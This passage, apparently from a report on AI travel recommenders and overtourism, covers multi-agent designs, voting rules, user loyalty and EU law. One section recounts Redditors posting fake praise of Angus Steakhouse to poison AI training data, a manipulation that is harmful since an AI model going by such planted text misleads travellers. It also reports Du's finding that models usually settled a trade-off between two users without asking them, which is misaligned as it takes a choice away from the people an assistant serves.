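To find out whether the models simply lacked information, Chen and colleagues gave them a list of 100 real restaurants in each neighbourhood and asked for the best ten for each customer. With 320 customers, each model made 3,200 choices, an average of 32 per restaurant. Random selection would have left out almost none. On average, a model never chose 41.5% of the restaurants, and nearly a fifth were chosen by none of the five models. Better data about local businesses would therefore solve only part of the problem.

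Without such a list, 31.1% of the models' suggestions did not match any real restaurant nearby. The list almost eliminated these mismatches. The 31.1% is not directly comparable with the single invented name in Bali, because Chen and colleagues counted every unmatched name. In Bali, 19.7% of names had no match at first, but many turned out to be alternative names for real venues.

Given the same 100 restaurants, the models also recommended more expensive, more distant and less visited ones to tourists than to locals. This could reduce crowding at the busiest restaurants, but it could also bring higher-spending customers to places used mostly by locals. The study did not measure the effects on prices or regular customers.

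### Three agents and a fixed procedure

Assistants follow written instructions, so a designer can ask for less crowding in plain language. In *Collab-REC*, Banerjee, Satish and colleagues (2026) tested one way to do this for city trips, using three "agents", copies of the same language model with different instructions. The personalisation agent follows the traveller's wishes, such as budget and month. The popularity agent accounts for how many visitors a city gets. The sustainability agent favours less crowded places and accounts for walkability, air quality and season.

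Each agent proposes ten cities from a catalogue of 200 in Europe. A moderator, which is ordinary software rather than a language model, then gives every proposed city the points

$$\frac{r + d - h}{\text{rank}}$$

from each agent that listed it. Here $r$ is the average share of the agent's own criteria that its ten cities meet, $d$ measures how little its list has changed since the last round, and $h$ is the share of its cities that are invalid because they are not in the catalogue or the moderator has already rejected them. If an agent has an $r$ of 0.7, a $d$ of 0.9 and no invalid cities, its first choice gets 1.6 points, its second 0.8 and its tenth 0.16.

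The moderator adds up the points from all rounds and publishes the top ten. The agents then revise their lists, replacing at most three cities. Under the stricter of two rules, the moderator permanently rejects any city in the top ten that even one agent leaves off its list. The process usually ends after about four rounds, when the list stops improving.

Banerjee and colleagues tested the system with 900 travel requests written by another language model. They measured relevance as the average share of the traveller's criteria that the recommended cities met, and concentration with the Gini coefficient across all the recommendations. The table compares a single prompt with the three agents under the stricter rule.

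| Model | Relevance, one prompt | Relevance, three agents | Gini, one prompt | Gini, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.465 | 0.657 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.520 | 0.648 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.632 | 0.661 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.616 | 0.647 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 4B | 0.615 | 0.650 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Olmo 7B | 0.536 | 0.666 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

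The three agents improved relevance with every model and reduced concentration with all but one. Claude's large gain needs some caution because the model failed to produce a usable list for about 157 of the 900 requests with a single prompt.

A much simpler system, which recommended the same popular cities to everyone, scored 0.676 on relevance, higher than any version with agents. Famous cities have many attractions and so meet many criteria. But its recommendations were highly concentrated, with a Gini of 0.95. A platform that judged systems by relevance alone would choose the one that concentrates visitors most, just as a platform that judged them by offline accuracy would reject the boost for quieter restaurants.

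The agents are also slow, taking about a minute to complete four rounds with Gemini. The comparison did not include a recommender trained on clicks, so it shows how to improve a language model's advice but not whether that advice is better than a booking site's.

### Who instructs the sustainability agent?

The researchers wrote the sustainability agent's instructions themselves and printed them in an appendix. They describe no consultation with residents of any of the 200 cities. The instructions tell the agent to reduce overtourism and, by default, to prefer less popular but well-established cities. Any sustainability preferences the traveller has stated take priority over the agent's defaults.

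The agent therefore uses low popularity as a stand-in for low harm, which would have made the chapel at Gaztelugatxe look like an ideal suggestion in 2016. Despite its name, the popularity agent has a similar bias, because it is instructed to favour cities with few or moderate numbers of visitors when the traveller expresses no preference. Two of the three agents thus favour less-visited cities from the start, so part of the fall in concentration comes from the models following their instructions.

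The moderator does not represent residents either. The points it gives depend on how well each agent meets its criteria, how stable the agent's list is and how high the agent ranks a city. The formula does not measure how one more visitor would affect the people who live there.

*SMTRec* (Som, Patil and Pervin, 2026) comes closer to including them by scoring each sight on community and economic benefit, as well as environmental impact, cultural heritage and governance. The paper demonstrates that a travel assistant can use such a score, but that does not show that the communities would agree with it.

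Residents can check written instructions, which few could do with a booking site's loss function. Anyone in Perugia could read a paragraph about how an assistant should describe the city and object to it. They might ask for the assistant to suggest the train, or to stop sending people to a certain viewpoint after ten at night. But a model may not apply the paragraph consistently. Banerjee and colleagues warn that when one prompt combines several goals, a small change in wording can alter which goal dominates. Residents would therefore also need to test the assistant's answers.

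### Londoners who recommended a steakhouse

Some residents have tried to influence assistants without being asked. In October 2024, a user of Reddit's London forum complained that influencers had ruined a sandwich stall in Borough Market, where the queue had grown to more than 200 people. Another user suggested sending the influencers to Angus Steakhouse instead, according to London Centric's *How a post on Reddit accidentally kickstarted the revival of Angus Steakhouse*. Londoners have joked for decades that the chain, which has branches in the busiest parts of central London, is a tourist trap.

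Within days, other users had posted at least five more threads of invented praise, and one commenter hoped that AI would learn from them and direct tourists accordingly, as Gizmodo's *Redditors Are Trying to Poison Google's AI to Keep Tourists Out* reported. The idea was plausible because Google had agreed earlier that year to pay Reddit $60 million for the right to train AI on its content. In the *Independent* column *Angus Steakhouse controversy proves that we can't sleepwalk into a world controlled by AI*, Coffey (2024) welcomed the joke as a demonstration of how easily people can fool such systems.

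It seems to have fooled them less than she expected. London Centric reported that the campaign failed to push the chain up Tripadvisor's rankings or into AI recommendations. But the residents had given the chain free advertising. Google searches for Angus Steakhouse rose sharply, and the company used electronic billboards to promote the claim that it served the best steak sandwich in London.

Even a successful campaign would have been a poor way for residents to express what they want. They were concerned that a stall could not cope with the crowds, but they wrote that a steak sandwich was excellent. A model relying on their text would have repeated a false claim about food without any information about the queues, and tourists who followed its advice would have spent their money on the wrong meal. London Centric's reporter spent £51 on a steak lunch at the restaurant residents had praised,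 and found it perfectly nice but not cheap.

Platforms also have good reason to remove false praise, since a restaurant could use the same trick against a competitor. Wang and colleagues describe several ways to detect fake reviews with language models. A filter built on these methods would treat the Londoners' joke as an attack, and they would still have no other way to tell the platform that their favourite stall was overcrowded.

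The results from Bali suggest that regulars who want to keep a café quiet might do better to agree not to write about it than to lie about it. Venues with few reviews and few mentions on the web rarely appeared in the assistants' answers, however good their ratings were. However, the café's owner might want more customers.

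## Who should set the trade-offs, and what does the law require?

Even if the Londoners could have told a platform about the queue at their sandwich stall, someone would still have had to decide how much weight to give their complaint against the wishes of the people queuing. In the town with the Square and the Riverside, the best split is 700 and 300 if residents' losses count half as much as tourists' gains, and 550 and 450 if they count double. The platform, the traveller, a local authority or the residents could choose the weight, and each has reasons to choose a different one.

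### The platform or the traveller

The platform sets the weight today because it writes the software, has the data, and can test a change on live users before keeping it. Robin Burke argued in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (2017) that the system owner's utility is ultimately the one to maximise. Other parties still get some protection under this approach. For example, a job site has a reason to keep job seekers satisfied because they may move to a competitor if they find its recommendations useless.

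Residents who have never used a booking site can't threaten to take their business elsewhere. Platforms usually earn a share of each transaction, and Burke and colleagues note that recommenders typically serve their operators' economic values. Platforms may have some commercial reason to consider residents. Müllner and colleagues cite research in which tourists who believed that all parties were treated fairly were more likely to recommend a place. But a platform that ranked crowded districts lower could lose bookings to a rival that didn't, so it would probably give residents' interests a low weight.

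Travellers could choose the weight with a visible setting, such as a slider for avoiding crowded places. This respects the traveller who makes the sacrifice, and nobody steers her without her knowledge. But she gets all the enjoyment of visiting the Square and suffers almost none of the harm. If every tourist in the town set the slider to 0.1, all 1,000 would still go to the Square, because a weight of 0.2 or less changes nothing.

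A committed minority could achieve more. If 300 tourists gave residents equal weight and the other 700 gave them none, the 300 would go to the Riverside. The net value would be 6,500, close to the best possible 6,600, but those 300 people would make the whole sacrifice.

Settings can also fail without anyone noticing. Stray and colleagues report that users can become more satisfied when given controls that have no effect, and may overlook even large effects of controls that work. Users who never open the settings get the default the platform chose.

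### The council or the residents

A council has to answer to residents who never use the app, and voters can remove it. It also controls other things that affect crowding, such as licences and local buses. But tourists and people in neighbouring towns don't vote there, so a council could reduce crowding at home by having apps send visitors to those towns. Tourist taxes and local businesses may instead encourage it to attract more visitors, and an appointed destination manager may be under even more pressure to do so.

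Korinek and Balwit (2022) observe in *Aligned with Whom?* that small groups generally agree more easily than large ones. This favours local decisions, but a smaller group also excludes more of the people affected.

Residents know the harm best, and a vote or a panel would give them a direct say, but they don't bear the tourists' losses. If the town's residents chose the split together, they would pick 500 and 500, which minimises the harm to themselves, and they might prefer fewer tourists altogether.

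A vote can also let one neighbourhood burden another. In the version of the town with 100 households around the Square and 900 along the Riverside, the 900 are better off if every tourist goes to the Square. They would win a vote by nine to one, and each household at the Square would then bear a cost of 50, compared with 18 when 600 tourists go there. A panel chosen by lot would have roughly the same majority, but its members would have to listen to the people they were outvoting. Equal seats for each neighbourhood, or a limit on the cost to any household, would protect the Square better.

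Korinek and Balwit explain why no voting system removes such problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that no general method can turn individual rankings into a consistent ranking for society unless one person dictates it. Korinek and Balwit suggest aligning AI systems with the choices that nearly everyone agrees on. In a tourist town, almost everyone might agree that an app should never recommend an unlicensed flat or an eroding path, even if they disagree about whether the Square should have 600 visitors or 650. A council could turn the points of agreement into firm rules and let platforms and travellers choose within them.

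### Should a recommender serve its user alone?

One objection to giving residents any weight in the software, no matter who sets that weight, is that a recommender should serve only its user and governments should deal with harm to others.

Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that chatbots should be loyal to their users because they present themselves as advisers. They should meet a standard like the fiduciary duty of a doctor or lawyer, who must act in the client's best interests. A chatbot would have to disclose conflicts of interest and might refuse to answer if a conflict was serious enough. *AI loyalty* (2020) argues that people could safely give a loyal system private information that a disloyal one should not have.

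US law imposes a duty of loyalty on human agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a shopping agent that finds an item for $425 but buys it for $450 because its company has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty. By the same reasoning, a travel assistant could not secretly favour a church because the council had asked it to. But Riedl and Desai stress that software is not legally the same as a human agent, and Erickson notes that chatbots currently owe their users no such duty.

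The other half of the objection is strong when a government charges for harm. With the earlier charges of 6 at the Square and 4 at the Riverside, even a perfectly loyal app could produce the best split without information about residents. An elected government also has a better claim than a software company to decide what residents' losses are worth.

But most towns charge nothing for crowding, so an app that serves only its users sends them all to the Square. Korinek and Balwit accept that existing laws on the operators of AI systems protect other people to some extent, but those laws may not cover the new harms that AI makes possible. They therefore also want rules that apply directly to AI systems, and impact assessments like those for new roads and airports. Governments can be slow to act even when they know about a problem. Amsterdam, for example, stopped hotels from adding beds nine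 years after it began trying to balance tourism with residents' lives.

Human agents' loyalty to their clients also has limits. Riedl and Desai point out that a client's authority never overrides the law. Erickson suggests that what an assistant should refuse to do could depend partly on whether it would harm others. Neither limit protects residents much, since one more visit to a crowded square is legal and does little harm by itself.

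The argument for loyalty to the traveller is strongest for an assistant that presents itself as a personal adviser. It is weaker for a booking site, whose list may already reflect the commission it earns. Even a loyal assistant could follow a limit that a council had set and published, as long as it told the traveller, much as a lawyer represents a client while following the rules of a court.

### Two voting rules, two winners

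If several parties have a say, the system must combine their preferences. A weighted sum requires a number for each gain and loss, but many voting rules require only rankings. For example, software agents for a traveller, local providers and residents could each rank four places for an afternoon visit, and a voting rule could combine those rankings.

| Place | Traveller | Providers | Residents | Borda points | Copeland points |
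|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1st | 1st | 4th | 6 | 3 |
| Museum | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 7 | 2 |
| Garden | 3rd | 4th | 2nd | 3 | 1 |
| Riverside | 4th | 3rd | 3rd | 2 | 0 |

The Borda rule gives 3 points for each first-place ranking, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for fourth. The Museum wins because nobody ranks it below second. The Copeland rule compares the places two at a time and gives a point to the one that most voters prefer. The Square wins because the traveller and the providers rank it first, even though the residents rank it last.

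Borda gives the residents a better result here but is easier to influence. If the Garden and the Riverside were not on the list, the Square would beat the Museum by 2 points to 1, although neither of the missing places could have won. Whoever draws up the list therefore has some power over the result. The providers could also get the result they want by ranking the Museum last, below places they like less. The Square would then win by 6 points to 5.

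In *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF*, Aird, All and colleagues (2023) tested several voting rules in a recommender that has an agent for each fairness concern. On a site where people lend small sums to borrowers around the world, for example, one agent promotes loans to countries with low funding rates. When a user arrives, the system decides which agents take part, usually favouring those whose concern has been poorly met lately and whose items suit that user. The chosen agents then vote alongside the ordinary recommender.

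The Copeland voting rule generally made recommendations fairer than the Borda rule did, though it also reduced accuracy more. But when every agent took part with a small weight, the recommender effectively outvoted them under Copeland and a similar rule. An agent for residents could likewise take part in the vote and have no influence on the list of recommendations.

*Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation* (Aird, Štefancová and colleagues, 2024) later tested three agents with different definitions of fairness, using film ratings and data from the same lending site. One agent's target was for 20% of recommended loans to come from sectors that rarely get funding. On the lending data, adding a bonus to the scores of the items each agent favoured worked best, achieving a combined fairness score above 0.9 out of 1 with no noticeable loss of accuracy. Borda improved fairness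 least but preserved accuracy somewhat better than Copeland.

These were tests on past data, and all the agents represented groups of items or their providers. The researchers had not yet fully consulted the groups concerned. In 2023 they also assumed that one organisation builds all the agents, so none has a reason to vote dishonestly. That assumption might not hold if a hotel association and a residents' group each wrote their own. Setting up the agents also takes work. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) left the system out of its comparison because the agents would have needed separate design and tuning for each of four datasets.

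*Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending this approach to people outside the transaction, using tourism as an example. Users, providers and third parties would each have at least one agent, usually a language model. The designers would first learn what providers and third parties want from existing research, surveys, interviews or workshops. The traveller would then type a request, and each agent would propose a list of recommendations. A voting rule would combine the lists, and the traveller would see how well the result met each party's goals. To discourage tactical voting, no agent could see another's instructions.

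Nobody has tested the full framework. The closest experiment is Collab-REC, whose designers wrote the sustainability agent's instructions themselves. Forster and colleagues also allow a party to have several agents, so deciding who gets an agent is another way of setting the weights. If residents and the environment had separate agents that both preferred the Museum, the Square's majority in the example would become a tie.

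Someone must also choose the voting rule, and an AI assistant may do so without being asked. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three language models the ratings of two users who had to share one of five options. In 1,200 cases, the option with the highest total rating differed from the one that was best for the less satisfied user. When nobody mentioned who should settle this, the models picked an option in 93% to 98% of responses. When the users asked to decide for themselves how to trade off their preferences, the models almost never picked an option, and instead asked the users. When two travellers consult an assistant, residents of their destination cannot make this request because they are not in the conversation.

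### Who took part in Graz and around the Mediterranean

Researchers in Graz, Austria, have considered these choices for a cycling app from the start-up Cyclebee. FFG, an Austrian funding agency, describes a project by Cyclebee and the Know Center research institute to give the app personalised and fair recommendations. Schoklitsch (2025), in *Fairness in AI*, reports the researchers' main conclusion that people must define the fairness goals before the system is built, starting with which group it should serve. The researchers recommend involving all the parties in the design but accept that the developers ultimately decide. Users want to adjust recommendations, and providers want to know the rules behind the ranking.

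The paper Schoklitsch cites is a literature review by Müllner and colleagues, so these conclusions don't come from a trial of the app. *Fair Recommendations for Cyclists* (2025) summarises an interview study on the same subject. The interviewees, who worked in tourism, thought a fair recommendation should above all suit the cyclist, for example by staying close to the planned route. They also thought it fair to reward businesses that cater for cyclists. They accepted measures against overtourism as part of fairness, but to a lesser degree. People who live along the routes might have ranked these priorities differently.

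In a larger study, *Scaling Responsible Artificial Intelligence For Sustainable Tourism in Mediterranean Cities*, Zeqiri and Ben Youssef (2026) examined how Mediterranean cities use AI to manage tourism. Between May 2024 and December 2025, they conducted 46 interviews with city officials, tourism businesses, technology companies and researchers in 19 cities or metropolitan areas across seven countries. The interviews lasted 35 to 80 minutes each, and the researchers coded the transcripts to find common themes.

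The interviewees described AI as useful for forecasting demand, guiding visitors to quieter places, making small businesses more visible and monitoring sensitive sites. In the Barcelona area, operators plan buses using forecasts of demand from particular flights and events. The fifth theme was that such tools help only if city departments cooperate and keep training their staff. These are reports from people involved in the work, not measurements of crowding before and after the tools were used.

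Zeqiri and Ben Youssef recommend that a city agree in advance on what will trigger action and who will take it. For instance, once crowding at a site passes a set level, a named department might introduce timed entry. For software that influences where visitors go, they also recommend audits, a way for staff to override it and a channel for complaints. These measures would give a council much more concrete authority over a recommender than a general commitment to balanced tourism would.

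Residents are not among the listed groups of interviewees, although some of the projects involve them. Sousse, in Tunisia, has an online complaints system that maps each problem and lets people track the response. A recommender could use such complaints to identify streets under pressure, but people without internet access or confidence in the council would be underrepresented. The Barcelona area also takes requests by telephone and in person.

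### What EU law requires

Several EU laws affect how travel services rank their options, and each protects or informs different people.

| Law | Who must comply | Main requirement | Whom it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | online platforms, except small firms | explain the main criteria behind recommendations and any options to change them | users |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | very large platforms and search engines | assess systemic risks every year and reduce them | the public |
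| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | very large platforms and search engines | offer recommendations that are not based on profiling | users |
| Platform-to-Business Regulation, Article 5 | booking platforms and search engines | disclose the main ranking criteria and whether payment affects them | businesses |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 6(5) | designated "gatekeepers" | rank on fair terms without favouring their own services | competing businesses |
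| Short-term Rental Regulation | rental platforms, in areas with a registration scheme | report guests and nights for each home | public authorities |

The strictest rules in the Digital Services Act apply to services that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission's first list, in April 2023, included Booking.com, Google Maps and Google Search but not Airbnb or Tripadvisor. An AI assistant comes under these rules only if the Commission designates it. Ricci points out that designated companies must also pay for an independent audit every year and explain the design of their recommenders to the authorities on request.

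The risks they must assess include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and people's well-being. Housing, crowding and the environment aren't on the list. A residents' group could argue that constant noise from holiday flats harms well-being, but it would have to show that this is a systemic risk of the platform. The Act's preamble encourages companies, but does not require them, to involve representatives of groups their services may affect, which would seem to include residents.

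The option without profiling protects privacy more than it protects destinations. A company could comply by showing everyone the same list of the most popular hotels, much like Airbnb's old list of destinations. Travellers who chose this option to avoid tracking might then stay in more crowded areas.

Businesses have stronger rights than residents. Under Article 5 of the Platform-to-Business Regulation, a hotel can learn from a platform's terms whether paying more commission would move it up the list. This right may not last, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the regulation on the grounds that newer laws overlap with much of it. Booking.com and Google Maps must also meet the stricter standard for gatekeepers, which probably allows a published rule that marks down all properties in an overcrowded district equally.

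The Short-term Rental Regulation, which has applied since 20 May 2026, is more useful to cities. Larger platforms must report monthly how many nights guests stayed in each registered home. A council can use this information to enforce limits such as Amsterdam's 15 or 30 nights a year, and to tell a spare room from a full-time holiday flat. But the reports don't include how often a platform recommended each home.

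A council that wanted to control the ranking itself would face a legal obstacle, because the EU's e-commerce directive generally leaves the regulation of an online service to the country where the company is established. That country is Ireland for Airbnb and the Netherlands for Booking.com. Cities have more freedom to regulate the homes being let. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a shortage of long-term rental housing can justify requiring a permit for short-term lets.

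None of these laws gives residents a right to influence how platforms rank listings. The Digital Services Act lets users complain to a national authority when a platform breaks the Act's rules, but those rules don't require platforms to consider neighbours when ranking. Residents can report illegal content, and the Act's preamble lists illegal accommodation offers as an example. A tenant could report the listing for an unlicensed holiday flat upstairs, and the platform would have to consider the report. If the flat is legal, the platform has no duty to show it to fewer people.
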